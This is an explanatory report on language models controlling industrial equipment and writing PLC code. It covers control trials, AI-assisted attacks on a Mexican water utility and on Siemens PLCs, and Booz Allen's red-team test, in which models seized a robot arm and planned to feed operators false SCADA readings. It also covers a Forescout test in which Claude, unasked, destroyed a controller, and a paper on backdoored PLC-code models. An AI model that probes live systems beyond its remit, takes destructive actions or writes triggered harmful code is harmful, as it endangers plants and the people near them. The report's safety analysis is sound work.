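Much of the damage came from the model gradually giving up the original targets. After the feed flow rose by 20%, the purity at the bottom drifted. In six of ten runs under one set of conditions, the model accepted the drifted reading as its next target, so the MPC controller stopped correcting the drift. In one run, the lighter component was heading for 69% of the bottom product instead of the intended 1%. Each target differed only slightly from the one before, so an operator who saw only one proposal might have accepted it. After Rosenthal changed one line of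 the instructions, the problem disappeared in all ten runs.

Tests with a second model, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super, could not confirm the advantage in runs that started away from the targets, because only 33 of those 800 runs finished. The disadvantage after a disturbance appeared again, but the error was about twice that of model predictive control (MPC), compared with ten times for the first model.

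### A factory with silent faults

Köhle and colleagues, most of whom work at Siemens, simulated a small factory that places wooden blocks on plates. Six stations surround a conveyor, and a model operates them through MCP by calling functions such as "move plate" and "inspect". They gave Gemma 4, an open model from Google, nine tasks and ran each ten times. They tried three designs: one agent for the whole factory, a central agent that directs one agent per station, and station agents that message each other.

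All three designs completed every run of the five ordinary tasks. The harder tasks included faults that the equipment didn't report. In one task, the conveyor reported moving a plate that hadn't moved. The central agent sent the plate around the other way in all ten runs, while the single agent did so in four and the station agents in five.

In another task, every block at one assembly station was defective. The single agent switched to the other station in all ten runs, but the central agent did so in only two. In the rest, it kept assembling and inspecting defective products for about 17 minutes, until time ran out. A real factory would also have lost parts and machine time.

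Before each choice, software removed any physically impossible action, such as inspecting a plate that wasn't in the station. The overall success rates of 87 to 93% therefore don't show how often the model would have tried an impossible action. Köhle and colleagues also didn't compare their agents with a conventional controller. As with the gripper in PLCWorld, an ordinary program can wait for a sensor's confirmation and raise an alarm if none comes, so their argument that engineers can't list silent faults in advance seems too strong for the conveyor. The model's real advantage would be finding another route that no engineer had programmed.

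### An accelerator and power grids

The Advanced Light Source in California is a particle accelerator that supplies more than 40 experimental stations with X-rays and similar light. Losing the beam typically stops dozens of experiments for at least half an hour. Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues connected an agent to the accelerator's control system, which has more than 230,000 readable or adjustable values (*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments*, 2025).

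In Hellert and colleagues' main example, a user asked for a script that would move certain magnets between the widest and narrowest gaps of the last three days and measure the beam at 30 positions. The agent found the right signals, looked up the range and wrote the script, which an operator had to approve before it could move anything. Preparing the measurement took a few minutes instead of several hours, and the measurement itself took about an hour. The script fixed the positions and waiting times, so the model didn't have to make decisions while the magnets moved. The researchers don't report how often such requests fail.

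Work on power grids seems to be at an earlier stage. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) lists at least five agent systems for grid operation and planning, some of which only advise. In *Grid-Orch* (2026), a model can use a grid simulator only through 36 defined functions and can't run code of its own. *Grid-Agent* (2025) goes further towards control by looking for faults such as overloads and proposing to reroute power, schedule batteries or reduce customers' demand. Numerical solvers do the calculations. Its developers describe the system as an exploration rather than something ready for use.

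### Barriers between the model and the equipment

Researchers have used several kinds of barrier to keep a bad decision from reaching the equipment.

| Trial | Equipment | Check on each command | What carries it out | If a check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sawada and colleagues | Real | Range of 18–26 °C; a person checks and enters it | The heating unit's own control | Not stated |
| *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* | Real, and a simulated copy | Expected temperature; power limits | The heaters directly | Model tries again; best attempt goes ahead |
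| Rosenthal | Simulated | Fixed rules, then a 30-minute simulation | MPC controller | Last accepted targets stay in force |
| Köhle and colleagues | Simulated | Software hides impossible actions | The station's built-in functions | Not stated |
| Hellert and colleagues | Real | An operator approves every script that changes settings | The accelerator's control system | Limited retries, then a new plan |

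Official guidance also favours having a person check a model's output. This worked in Yokohama, where people had five sets of temperatures to check each day. It would be harder with Rosenthal's column, which gets a new pair of targets every five minutes. An operator would have 96 pairs to check in an eight-hour shift, and after approving 90 may not look closely at the next. Checking is easier for the accelerator's operators, who can read one script before an hour of measurements.

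In one arrangement, the model chooses a target and a conventional PID or MPC controller makes the fast adjustments needed to reach it. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) describes a water-tank study that compared this with direct control. A model that operated the tank directly failed to control it, while one that only adjusted a PID controller's settings improved the controller's performance under normal conditions but made erratic changes when a sensor drifted. The conventional controller can't check whether its target is sensible, as Rosenthal's drifting column shows.

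A **fixed range** is the simplest barrier, and it catches gross errors. In the heater trial, the check on power sent proposals back 20 times. But a range can't detect a wrong value inside it. Even with the 3.2-metre limit on the pumping station's `StopLevel`, a model could choose 2.1 metres, just above the starting level, and wear out the pumps by switching them too often. Hellert and colleagues' software can also restrict which signals a model may change.

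**A simulation before the action.** Rosenthal's version works like this:

1. Software copies the current state of the column.
2. It runs the copy 30 minutes ahead with the proposed targets.
3. It compares the result with nine limits on purity, liquid levels and flows.
4. If the copy breaks a limit, the software blocks the proposal, keeps the last accepted targets and records which limit was broken and by how much.

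In the conditions where the model had abandoned its targets, the check cut the median accumulated error from 6.40 to 0.49. But it let the first steps of the drift through, because each was harmless for the next 30 minutes. It then blocked the model's later attempt to return to the original target, because such a large change would have required a negative flow, which is impossible.

Most of its other interventions had little to do with the model. The intended purity at the top was exactly equal to the upper limit, so tiny overshoots counted as violations, which explained 534 of the 590 blocked proposals. Under one set of conditions, all 50 runs stopped at the first decision because there was no earlier accepted target to use. A plant would have to leave a margin between its normal targets and its limits.

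Rosenthal's check also had an advantage it could not have at a real plant, because the "plant" was a simulation and the copy matched it perfectly. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) addresses differences between simulation and plant more directly. Its framework is designed for lines that process long sheets of material from one roll to another. A model compares the line's measured behaviour with the simulation, looks for the cause of any difference and proposes new controller settings, which must pass a simulated safety test before they reach the hardware.

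**Fallback to ordinary control.** *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* recommends handing over to a cautious standard policy or a human operator when the model can't find an acceptable action. Its heater trial instead applied the best attempt available. Rosenthal's fallback is the last accepted target, which may have drifted by the time it is needed. At the pumping station, returning to a value that an engineer chose beforehand, such as a `StopLevel` of 3.0 metres, would be safer than keeping the model's last value.

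### Flexible requests and proven controllers

The best argument for using models is that they reduce the work of setting up a task. The accelerator's users could describe in a few sentences an unusual experiment that would otherwise have taken someone who knew the machine hours to program. In Yokohama, GPT-4, which cost $3.62 a day, could balance comfort against electricity use without anyone first building a mathematical model of the office.

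Skilled engineers are also scarce. Neubauer and colleagues note that many buildings are decades old and poorly documented, and that connecting an advanced controller often costs more than it would save. They consider language models more promising for sorting out sensor names and documents, or for explaining a conventional controller's recommendations to operators, than for running the equipment. These uses would address the shortage without relying on the model's judgement from minute to minute.

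There are good alternatives to language models for the control itself. Sawada and colleagues cite a trial in which model predictive control (MPC) cut the energy for heating and cooling a real office building by 40% over two months. *Energy performance evaluation of the ASHRAE Guideline 36 control* reports a 45% reduction in a US test building from control sequences published by ASHRAE, the heating and cooling engineers' society. The buildings and baselines differ, so these figures don't show which method is best. But they are close to GPT-4's 47.92%, and they come from controllers that engineers can analyse and that respond consistently to the same inputs.

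GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, and current models would probably make fewer physics mistakes. Better reasoning wouldn't necessarily make them faster, though, and Rosenthal's trial, which used a 2026 model, still found a large loss in routine control. Köhle and colleagues suggest an alternative that avoids both problems by having the agents write a program instead of commanding the equipment. The agents could work out a production sequence in a simulator, and an engineer could approve it before it ran on real machines.

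Sawada and colleagues didn't compare GPT-4 with MPC or the ASHRAE sequences in the same office, so it is still unclear whether a model should choose a building's setpoints. A fair comparison would also have to last longer than the 13 days for which GPT-4 ran the Yokohama office without the map. Neubauer and colleagues want at least a full heating or cooling season of evidence for systems that respond to people's comfort.

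## Documented incidents and laboratory attack tests

A search of news coverage found no case in which a language model's code or commands disrupted a working plant, though incident databases or regulators' files could contain one that the press missed. Attackers used models in at least two campaigns reported in 2026, one against a Mexican water utility and one against Siemens controllers in the United States, but neither report confirms a physical effect. In laboratory tests, a model moved a robot arm at one company, and a model's test program permanently disabled a controller at another.

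### Why a plant's own failure might stay hidden

In joint guidance, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate name two ways a plant's own AI could cause harm. The AI's model of the process could drift from the real process over time, or the AI could bypass a safety procedure. Operators on shift might not recognize either problem as an AI failure.

The lack of a public case may mean that such failures are rare, but there would probably be few or no public cases even if they were fairly common, because several things have to happen before a case becomes public.

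Before a failure can be attributed to a language model, someone has to trace it to a particular piece of code and find out who or what wrote that code. Plants generally have no duty to record authorship. The misspelt signal name at Taum Sauk would have looked the same if a model had typed it, and a project's Git history might not show the difference. Smaller faults may not be traced to code at all. If a pump stops for no obvious reason, an operator may reset it and log a PLC fault.

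The plant then has to report the incident, but official channels are mostly meant for reporting attacks. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), by NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, encourages US organisations to report "suspicious or criminal activity", which does not include coding mistakes. It asks for the date, place and type of activity, the number of people affected and the equipment used, but not for the origin of any code. Some energy companies have separate duties to report incidents to the Department of Energy.

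Public databases that rely on the press add little to this. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, describes a laboratory experiment. The monitor classifies news articles, so it would not include a fault that a plant quietly fixed. Counting its entries would therefore not show how often AI damages industrial equipment, because the count would include this test and omit unreported failures.

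The absence of a public case puts no useful limit on the real failure rate, because vendors don't publish the number of plants running model-written code and nobody knows what share of failures becomes public. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 plants ran such code for a year, 60 of them had a failure because of it, and one failure in 20 became public with the model identified. That would produce three public cases on average, with a 5% chance of none, so a year without a case could not rule out a failure rate of 6%. If every failure became public, a year without a case would rule out any rate much above 0.3%.

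### The Monterrey water utility

In January 2026, an unknown intruder broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility serving Monterrey, Mexico. The intruder used Claude to plan the intrusion and write the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data. Gambit Security, a research firm, recovered the intruder's files in February and asked Dragos, an OT security company, to help examine them.

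The evidence is better than usual for an attack of this kind. Dragos's *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of the recovered files, most of them malicious scripts that the models had written. One script was 17,000 lines long. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a notice to the water industry, and the OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) give the same account. WaterISAC's notice repeats Dragos's findings, however, so it isn't independent confirmation.

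The intruder was stealing data from several Mexican government bodies and showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial control. While surveying the utility's network, Claude found a server that connects the business systems to the platform for monitoring and controlling equipment. It identified the server's purpose and rated it a valuable target. According to WaterISAC, nobody had explicitly told it to look for operational technology. Claude then made many automated login attempts, all of which failed. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder had entered the control systems, and it reports no effect on the water supply.

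Claude changed the direction of this intrusion. It found that server within hours of the intruder gaining access, while a data thief who knew nothing about waterworks might have overlooked it. A utility can therefore no longer assume that an intruder in its office network will miss the route to the pumps.

Dragos concludes that firewalls, passwords and patches are becoming insufficient by themselves and that plants also need to monitor their control networks. Dragos sells such monitoring, and the attackers in Monterrey did not get past the login page. The company also writes that the models used well-known techniques and contributed nothing new specific to OT, and that it has not seen real attackers with AI that can disrupt infrastructure by itself.

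### Scripts aimed at Siemens controllers

The Monterrey intruder never got past the office network, but the five US agencies describe attacks on the controllers themselves. In advisory AA26-231A, dated 19 August 2026, they warn that unidentified attackers are using AI-generated scripts against Siemens S7 PLCs, mainly in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings. The scripts can read and change a controller's memory, settings and ladder logic.

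The agencies state some things as fact, offer others as their judgement, and mention others only as possibilities. Press summaries tend to blur these.

| Status in the advisory | Content |
|---|---|
| Stated as happening | Attackers look for poorly protected S7 controllers in the US. They use scripts that AI helped to write, disguised as monitoring tools, and read and write data in controllers. |
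| Judged likely | The attackers want lasting knowledge of these sites so that they can disrupt critical infrastructure later. |
| Described as possible | Interrupted processes, danger to staff, damaged equipment, and knock-on effects at connected sites. |
| Not claimed | That these scripts have disrupted or damaged any plant. |

The agencies also don't name the attackers or the AI models, say how many controllers were affected, or explain how they could tell that AI had helped to write the scripts. Without that explanation, it is hard for outsiders to judge how much the models contributed. The description could fit an attacker who had a chatbot generate the whole script or one who wrote most of it by hand and asked a chatbot to fix an error.

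Writing data is the most worrying of these activities. At the pumping station, the controller's data would include `StopLevel`, so someone who can write to it could change when the pumps stop. The agencies don't say what the attackers changed. They suggest that the attackers may have been exploring, testing their abilities or preparing for something later, and that disruptive writes could come later. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance, development and testing "rather than confirmed destructive attacks".

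Siemens' safety controllers are also on the list of targeted models, but the agencies don't report that anyone has gained access to a safety controller.

Brian Proctor, who runs the OT security testing company Frenos, is more pessimistic. He told Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, that the activity is the first half of an operation to cause physical effects and that the second half takes little effort. This is plausible for a controller that already accepts an attacker's writes. It is less convincing for the physical process it controls, because an attacker who wants a particular result still has to learn what each value does at that site.

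Other attacks in 2026 caused physical harm. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that over six months attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and stopped a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Greig reports intrusions at dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states, allegedly involving Iranian attackers, and writes that the August advisory appears to show the campaign spreading beyond water. Neither the articles nor the advisory attributes the flooding to AI-written scripts.

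Most of the recommended defences would be just as useful against scripts that people wrote. The agencies tell plants to keep PLCs off the internet, install security updates, restrict who can connect and watch for unusual activity. They single out plants that let contractors connect remotely, because the owner may not know that a contractor's link has exposed a controller. In Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026), Benny Czarny, head of the security company OPSWAT, similarly advises removing the attacker's path to the controller before worrying about how to detect AI.

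Two of the suggested warning signs depend on up-to-date engineering records. One is a configuration change with no work order, and the other is a difference between the ladder logic in the controller and the copy on file. If a plant's records are out of date, routine changes by its own engineers would trigger so many false alarms that staff could miss a real intrusion.

The agencies also recommend looking for connections that seem to come from an automated script. This will be harder in a plant that has connected its own agent to its controllers, since the agent's normal traffic is automated too. Such a plant would need to know which computer the agent runs on and which values it may change, and treat everything else as suspect.

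### Booz Allen's test factory

Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, let several advanced models attack a small factory built in its laboratory in Virginia. The factory was isolated from the outside world and had hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, a SCADA system, a motor drive and a robot arm, arranged in separate network zones like those of a working plant. The testers gave the models a bare outline of the network, with no engineering documents and no advice about OT.

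The models achieved all eight objectives Booz Allen had set. In one run, a model went from breaking through the outer boundary to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In the last test, a model found the robot arm, took control of it and moved it. The models had to get a tester's approval before any physical action, a rule that a real attacker would have no reason to follow.

Pogorelec writes that the models mostly did what a skilled engineer could have done, using the devices' ordinary functions and default passwords, but finished in a single run what would take several specialists days. That comparison seems to be based on general experience rather than on timing a human team in the same factory.

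One model that took over the control room screens had also found a gateway with open connections to 14 industrial devices, including every PLC it had identified. It worked out that it could send commands to the controllers while the screens showed false information. In such an attack on the pumping station, an operator could see a level of 2.5 metres on the screen while the tank overflowed. A gauge on the tank whose readings don't pass through the SCADA system would show the real level, and a separate safety system could still stop the pumps.

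The factory had firewalls, separated zones and security software. These slowed the models or triggered alerts, but the models often changed their approach and carried on. Alerts stop an intruder only if someone responds, and Pogorelec describes no defenders trying to shut the models out. The factory was also easier to attack because some devices still had their default passwords. Many real plants have the same weakness, but the test doesn't show how the models would do against a plant that had fixed such basic weaknesses and had staff watching the network.

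The equipment itself blocked some commands. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. Such protections cost little and work even when nobody in the control room has noticed an intruder.

Booz Allen chose both the factory's defences and the eight objectives, so a perfect score partly reflects how hard it made the test. The firm also sells security services, and its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 completed assessments of industrial systems. Six weeks before the test became public, Booz Allen (2026) launched a product for defending against AI attackers and reported that a leading model could take over a whole network without human guidance. These commercial interests don't make the results wrong, but they are a good reason to want the same test from someone who doesn't sell such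 defences.

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2026), a US government laboratory, has tried using the same speed for defence. It used its ALOHA system to recreate an attack of more than 100 steps on a simulated water treatment plant, so that defenders could find gaps, close them and repeat the attack. The reconstruction took three hours, and PNNL says most systems would have needed weeks. The result warrants the same caution as Booz Allen's because PNNL developed ALOHA itself and the plant was a simulation.

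### The controller that Forescout disabled

Forescout's test, reported in September 2026, went much more slowly. Its researchers had a working attack on one model of PLC from the German maker WAGO and wanted Claude to adapt it to a similar model. Claude succeeded only with a lot of help from a researcher, who corrected it when it followed false leads and analysed the wrong code, and supplied missing information. The final stage alone took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model usage. Forescout accepts that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI.

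This is consistent with Booz Allen's 16-minute result, because Booz Allen's models could mostly use functions that the devices already offered to anyone who connected, whereas Claude had to exploit a flaw inside a closed device without seeing its source code. Together, the tests suggest that plants should first deal with exposed controllers and default passwords, where models already save attackers the most time. Forescout expects attackers to prefer easier methods for now, but warns plants not to ignore a flaw merely because it looks hard to exploit.

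The researchers then asked Claude to turn the attack into a tool for controlling the PLC remotely. Claude tried a series of test programs on the device, and one of them overwrote part of its permanent memory. The controller never worked again, but no machinery was attached to it, so nothing else was damaged. In a working pumping station, the pumps would have had no controller until someone installed a spare and loaded an up-to-date copy of the program, assuming the plant had both.

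Nobody had asked Claude to destroy the controller. Forescout concludes that "an authorized agent taking the wrong action" is a more immediate danger than an agent that decides to attack a plant. Of these tests, this one comes closest to showing harm from a plant's own use of a model. It still differs from ordinary use, because an engineering assistant doesn't normally write directly to a controller's internal memory, and the tools that CODESYS describes can't even download a program to it. Claude's habit of trying something on a live device to see what happens is still relevant to such assistants. An agent that works this way is fairly harmless on a simulator or a spare controller, and a plant could restrict it to those.

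Forescout is a security company, and its account of the test also promotes its own framework for automated defence. Under the framework, plants would decide in advance which defensive actions software may take on its own, since human approval of every step may be too slow against automated attacks. Forescout also wants human experts to stay involved in decisions that affect safety. These two aims can conflict, because software that cuts off a suspect controller also interferes with equipment in operation.

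### Models that someone has tampered with

These attackers all have to get into a plant's network, but someone who can tamper with a code-writing model may not need to, because the plant's own engineers would install the harmful program.

In *Watch Out Your Industrial Copilots*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed that extra training can make language models write ordinary PLC code for most requests but harmful code when a request contains an innocent-looking trigger. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. When the trigger was present, the attack succeeded 82.92% of the time on average across the models tested. The paper appeared at ACL, an academic conference on computational linguistics, and is not tied to a security product.

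The harmful programs were more than 95% similar in meaning to harmless ones, by the researchers' measure, and they passed code quality checks. Harmful logic could look like an ordinary coding error, such as the pumping station's misplaced cutoff, so a reviewer who found it would probably have little reason to suspect the model.

An and colleagues also found that existing defences didn't work against their trigger. The success rate measures only the code the models produced, not effects on equipment. For a plant to be harmed, an engineer would have to make a request that set off the backdoor, accept the code and download it, and the plant's tests would have to miss the fault.

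The attacker must also be able to train the model or replace it with an altered copy. Plant operators who use a large vendor's hosted model have to trust the vendor to prevent this. Operators who run a local model to keep their code in-house must prevent it themselves, so they should know where their copy came from and who has retrained it since.

Formal verification also offers some protection against a tampered model if an engineer writes the properties without the model's help. It would still miss harmful logic that no property covers.

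## What functional safety standards require of model-written code

Faulty code does the most harm in a safety instrumented system, because little may be left to stop an accident if that system fails. Engineers build these systems under IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, or under standards derived from it. The current edition, from 2010, has no rule for code written by a language model. Its rules on software tools put a model that writes safety logic in the strictest class, and the model's users can't supply the usual evidence for that class. An engineer can instead treat the model's output as a draft and verify all of it, which is practical for a short interlock but much harder for a large program. The final vote on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC has not yet published that edition.

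### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

Under IEC 61508, before engineers consider the software, they list the ways the equipment could hurt people or the environment and estimate how likely and how serious each one is. One scheme combines six grades of likelihood, from frequent to incredible, with four of consequence, from negligible to catastrophic. The engineers must reduce any risk that is too high, preferably by making the design safer, then with protective devices, and only then with warnings to users. At the pumping station, a wide overflow pipe that carried the water away harmlessly would be a safer design, and a high-level cutoff would be a protective device.

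A safety function brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, to protect against a specific hazardous event. The IEC grades the reliability required of a safety function in four safety integrity levels (SILs). If the function is needed no more than once a year, the measure is the average probability that it fails dangerously when needed. If it is needed more often or runs continuously, the measure is the number of dangerous failures per hour.

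| Level | Dangerous failures per demand (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

Suppose there are houses below the tank, and the owner adds a separate safety cutoff with its own small controller. The ordinary level control fails about once every ten years, and the owner will tolerate one overflow in 5,000 years. The cutoff must then fail no more than once in every 500 times it is needed, which falls within safety integrity level (SIL) 2.

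### Random and systematic failures

A relay in the cutoff may weld shut after years of use. This is a random hardware failure, and engineers can estimate its rate from records of many similar relays. If the program has the cutoff lines in the wrong place, the failure is systematic. It has a definite cause, recurs whenever the same conditions do, and can be removed only by changing the design or the way people work. *IEC 61508* (EL-Sayed, 2024), a set of slides from the certification company UL Solutions, lists programming faults, incorrect test procedures and software tools among the systematic causes. Code doesn't wear out, so its own failures are all systematic.

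In general, nobody can put a probability on systematic failures, as IEC acknowledges in the draft of the third edition's software part, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025). IEC instead sets requirements for how people specify, design, test and change the software, and these are stricter at higher safety integrity levels. A developer who meets all the requirements may claim the target failure rate for the safety function.

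The claim therefore depends on a record of work as much as on the code. *Can AI Code Be Safe?*, from the chip maker Analog Devices, lists 16 properties that this work should produce, such as completeness, freedom from ambiguity and the ability to be safely modified. More than 200 requirements contribute to them. Analog Devices asks whether developers could still produce this evidence if AI generated the software, but does not answer.

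### Why a pass rate doesn't give a safety integrity level

GPT-5.5 failed 15.61% of the tasks in CycleBench. This rate can't be compared with the SIL table above, because it is the share of programs that failed, while the table's limits apply to the share of demands on which one installed safety function fails. Even a 95% pass rate would therefore not show that a model meets SIL 1.

Suppose a model writes cutoff programs for 100 stations and 95 are correct. In the other five, the level rule overrides the cutoff. When the level sensor sticks at a low reading, the 95 correct programs stop the pumps every time and the five faulty ones never do, so none of the programs has a 5% chance of failing on each demand.

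The benchmark figure could also overstate or understate the risk, because CycleBench counts harmless faults and misses any that its fixed inputs don't trigger. It also tests code that no engineer has reviewed. Other AI scores don't measure how often a safety function would fail either. In Pro2Future's research project *SafeFlow* (2025), one assistant wrote test code for PLC programs with 93% correctness, and another passed an official functional safety exam with 70%.

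A long record of operation could in principle support a failure rate. EL-Sayed works out how long it would have to be for software that should fail no more than once per million hours, the strict end of SIL 1:

```
0.95 = 1 − e^(−t / 1,000,000)
t ≈ 3,000,000 hours
```

If a program runs for three million hours without failing, an engineer can be 95% confident that it fails no more than once per million hours on average, because a program with a higher rate would have had more than a 95% chance of failing in that time. One controller would need about 340 years to run that long, and 100 controllers with the same program would need about three and a half. Reaching 99% confidence takes 4.6 million hours, and SIL 2 requires ten times as long. Any change to the program restarts the count. By comparison, all 61,424 scans in CycleBench would last about ten minutes at 10 milliseconds each, spread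 over 301 different tasks.

A model can't have a SIL of its own. A note in the 2025 draft of Part 1, which the British standards body BSI released for comment, allows people to apply the standard to a tool but not to assign a final SIL to part of a safety function. The third edition also separates the SIL a function needs from the "systematic capability" its software achieves. Systematic capability is a measure of confidence that the developers have avoided and controlled systematic faults.

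### Tool classes T1, T2 and T3

IEC (2010) includes support tools in the scope of the second edition's software part because a faulty tool can introduce faults into the safety system. It sorts offline tools, which engineers use before the system runs, into three classes. The last column of the table applies these classes to a language model.

| Class | What the tool's output can do | Conventional example | A model in the same role |
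|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Cannot contribute to the executable code | Text editor, requirements tool | Helps to draft the safety requirements |
| T2 | Can fail to reveal a fault but cannot create one in the code | Static analysis, test harness generator | Writes tests for the cutoff |
| T3 | Can contribute to the executable code, directly or indirectly | Optimising compiler | Writes the cutoff |

The class depends on the job, so the same chatbot could be in all three on one afternoon.

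According to EL-Sayed, the developers of the safety system must do the following for a T3 tool:

- Justify the choice of tool.
- Have evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation.
- Document how they validated it, including any failures.
- Record the tool in the configuration baseline, the fixed list of everything that went into the system.
- Qualify each new version.

If evidence of conformity is missing, the second edition requires effective measures to control the failures that a fault in the tool could cause in the finished system.

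EL-Sayed criticises these rules because the requirements for T2 and T3 tools don't rise with the SIL, and because IEC requires no risk analysis of the tools. A T1 tool needs no qualification even if its errors could affect safety. This gap matters more with language models than with text editors. A model that drafts the pumping station's safety requirements is only a T1 tool, but if it leaves out the stuck level sensor, engineers could build and verify a cutoff that doesn't cover that case.

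### The model as a T3 tool

A model that writes logic for a safety controller fits the definition of T3 because its text becomes the program. The word "indirectly" in the definition seems to cover cases where an engineer copies the text by hand. An agent that edits the project directly fits even more clearly.

Treating the model as a T3 tool would have practical benefits. A plant would have to record the model and version it used, which its Git history might not contain. It would also have to reassess the model whenever the vendor replaced it, even if the product kept the same name.

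Evidence that a tool works correctly is harder to produce for a language model than for a compiler. A compiler's developers can test it against the definition of the programming language, which fixes what each statement means. No comparable specification defines which program a language model should write in reply to "stop the pumps at high level". The same prompt can also give a different result tomorrow, as Leif Driebold of the testing company BTC Embedded Systems points out in a talk for the Safety Critical Systems Club's October 2026 seminar, *AI in a Safety Workflow*. Benchmark results could form part of a validation record, but an error rate of about one program in six would be unacceptable in a compiler.

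A narrower tool may be easier to justify than one that writes code. NVIDIA's *Applying AI to safety critical product development* (2026) describes a generative AI reviewer for the software requirements of DriveOS, the company's operating system for vehicles. NVIDIA classified the reviewer as a tool under ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard. The model's output can vary, but its inputs and the surrounding process are fixed, and people oversee the system. The reviewer can miss a fault in the requirements, but it doesn't write the vehicle's code. NVIDIA's stated longer-term objective is AI generation overseen by AI reviewers and people.

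### The output as a draft

On the other reading, the engineer who adopts the code becomes its author, and the model is like a textbook or a colleague with a suggestion. Under IEC 61508, developers rely on reviews, tests and analysis to find a human programmer's mistakes, and don't have to prove that the programmer makes none. These checks work on the code whoever wrote it.

Driebold similarly argues that AI output can be trusted only after independent checks that give the same answer every time, such as formal verification, tests based on the requirements, and measurements of how much code the tests cover. These used to be slow and expensive because engineers had to write the formal requirements and tests by hand. Driebold expects AI to take over much of that preparation, while conventional tools determine whether the code passes. His employer has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but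 it fits the evidence on formal verification, as long as a person checks that the properties being verified are the right ones.

Full verification is realistic for the pumping station's cutoff. The engineer can specify the required property before asking for any code, prove that the finished program satisfies it, and wet the probe on site to check the wiring.

It is much harder for a large program. Ben Fulford, of the engineering firm BMT, told the same seminar about using a model for hazard and operability studies, in which engineers work through a plant looking for ways it could go wrong. The first attempt was about 80% right, its mistakes were easy to spot, and an engineer could check every line. His current tool produces thousands of accurate lines in minutes. Fulford thinks that nobody can properly review them all, and that asking someone to do so turns human oversight into "theatre".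 He was talking about hazard studies, but CODESYS has similar doubts about code.

Fulford suggests putting automatic checks around the model, including an AI judge that sorts the output for the human reviewer. In safety software, a judge that can miss a fault would itself be a T2 tool, so the plant would have to justify using it as well as the model that writes the code.

Besides checks on the finished code, IEC functional safety standards require developers to provide a design and a trace from each requirement to the code that meets it. An engineer who starts with a model's draft has to produce these afterwards. If the same model writes them, they could repeat any misunderstanding in the code.

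The draft reading is more workable for now, at least for short safety functions. But it probably doesn't take the model out of class T3, because IEC defines the class by what a tool's output can do, not by how carefully people check it. An assessor could accept the verification and still ask the engineer to justify the tool. Without evidence that the model conforms to a specification, the engineer would need measures against failures in the finished system. Tests before the download might not be enough. A second cutoff that uses a separate probe and a relay instead of software would be stronger, because it would still work if the model's code was wrong.

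### What certifiers and the 61508 Association have published

None of the certifiers' documents described here settles which reading is right. TÜV AUSTRIA's (2025) catalogue is for auditing AI systems in safety-critical applications, which differs from auditing ordinary code that an AI wrote. At the October seminar, Iain Bowes of TÜV SÜD spoke about AI that staff use without their employer's knowledge. A safety assessor would have to find out about such use before classifying the tool.

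The 61508 Association, whose members include manufacturers, plant operators and assessors, hasn't announced a position either. The agenda for its *T6A Symposium* on 25 November 2026 included a 50-minute panel on AI, led by Jon Wiggins of the certifier DEKRA, but contained no guidance.

The car industry may produce rules first. Hugues Bonnin, of the automotive supplier AUMOVIO, belongs to an ISO group working on how to evaluate and qualify AI-based tools. He planned to cover both the strengths and the blind spots of that work at the seminar. *Culture Clashes* (2026), a paper for the engineering society SAE, analyses possible uses of language models throughout safety engineering. It concludes that the models are likely to make the work substantially more efficient, but that they are still prone to errors and their output may not meet the required quality.

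### AI inside a safety function and AI used to develop one

The German occupational safety commission, KAN, found no usable information on AI in IEC 61508 (*Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*). Experts on AI and on functional safety then jointly wrote a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It distinguishes between AI that performs a safety function, AI that people use to design and develop one, and AI that controls equipment while conventional safety functions protect it.

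The report's example scheme has six usage levels. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) has adopted the report unchanged as a national standard. The pumping station examples are invented, and those for B1 and B2 assume that "automated decision-making" refers to decisions made by the finished function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the pumping station |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, able to make automated decisions | A model decides when to cut power to the pumps |
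| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A model reports that the probe may be failing |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A model writes the safety cutoff |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | A model writes a diagnostic display for the safety system |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | A model chooses `StopLevel` |
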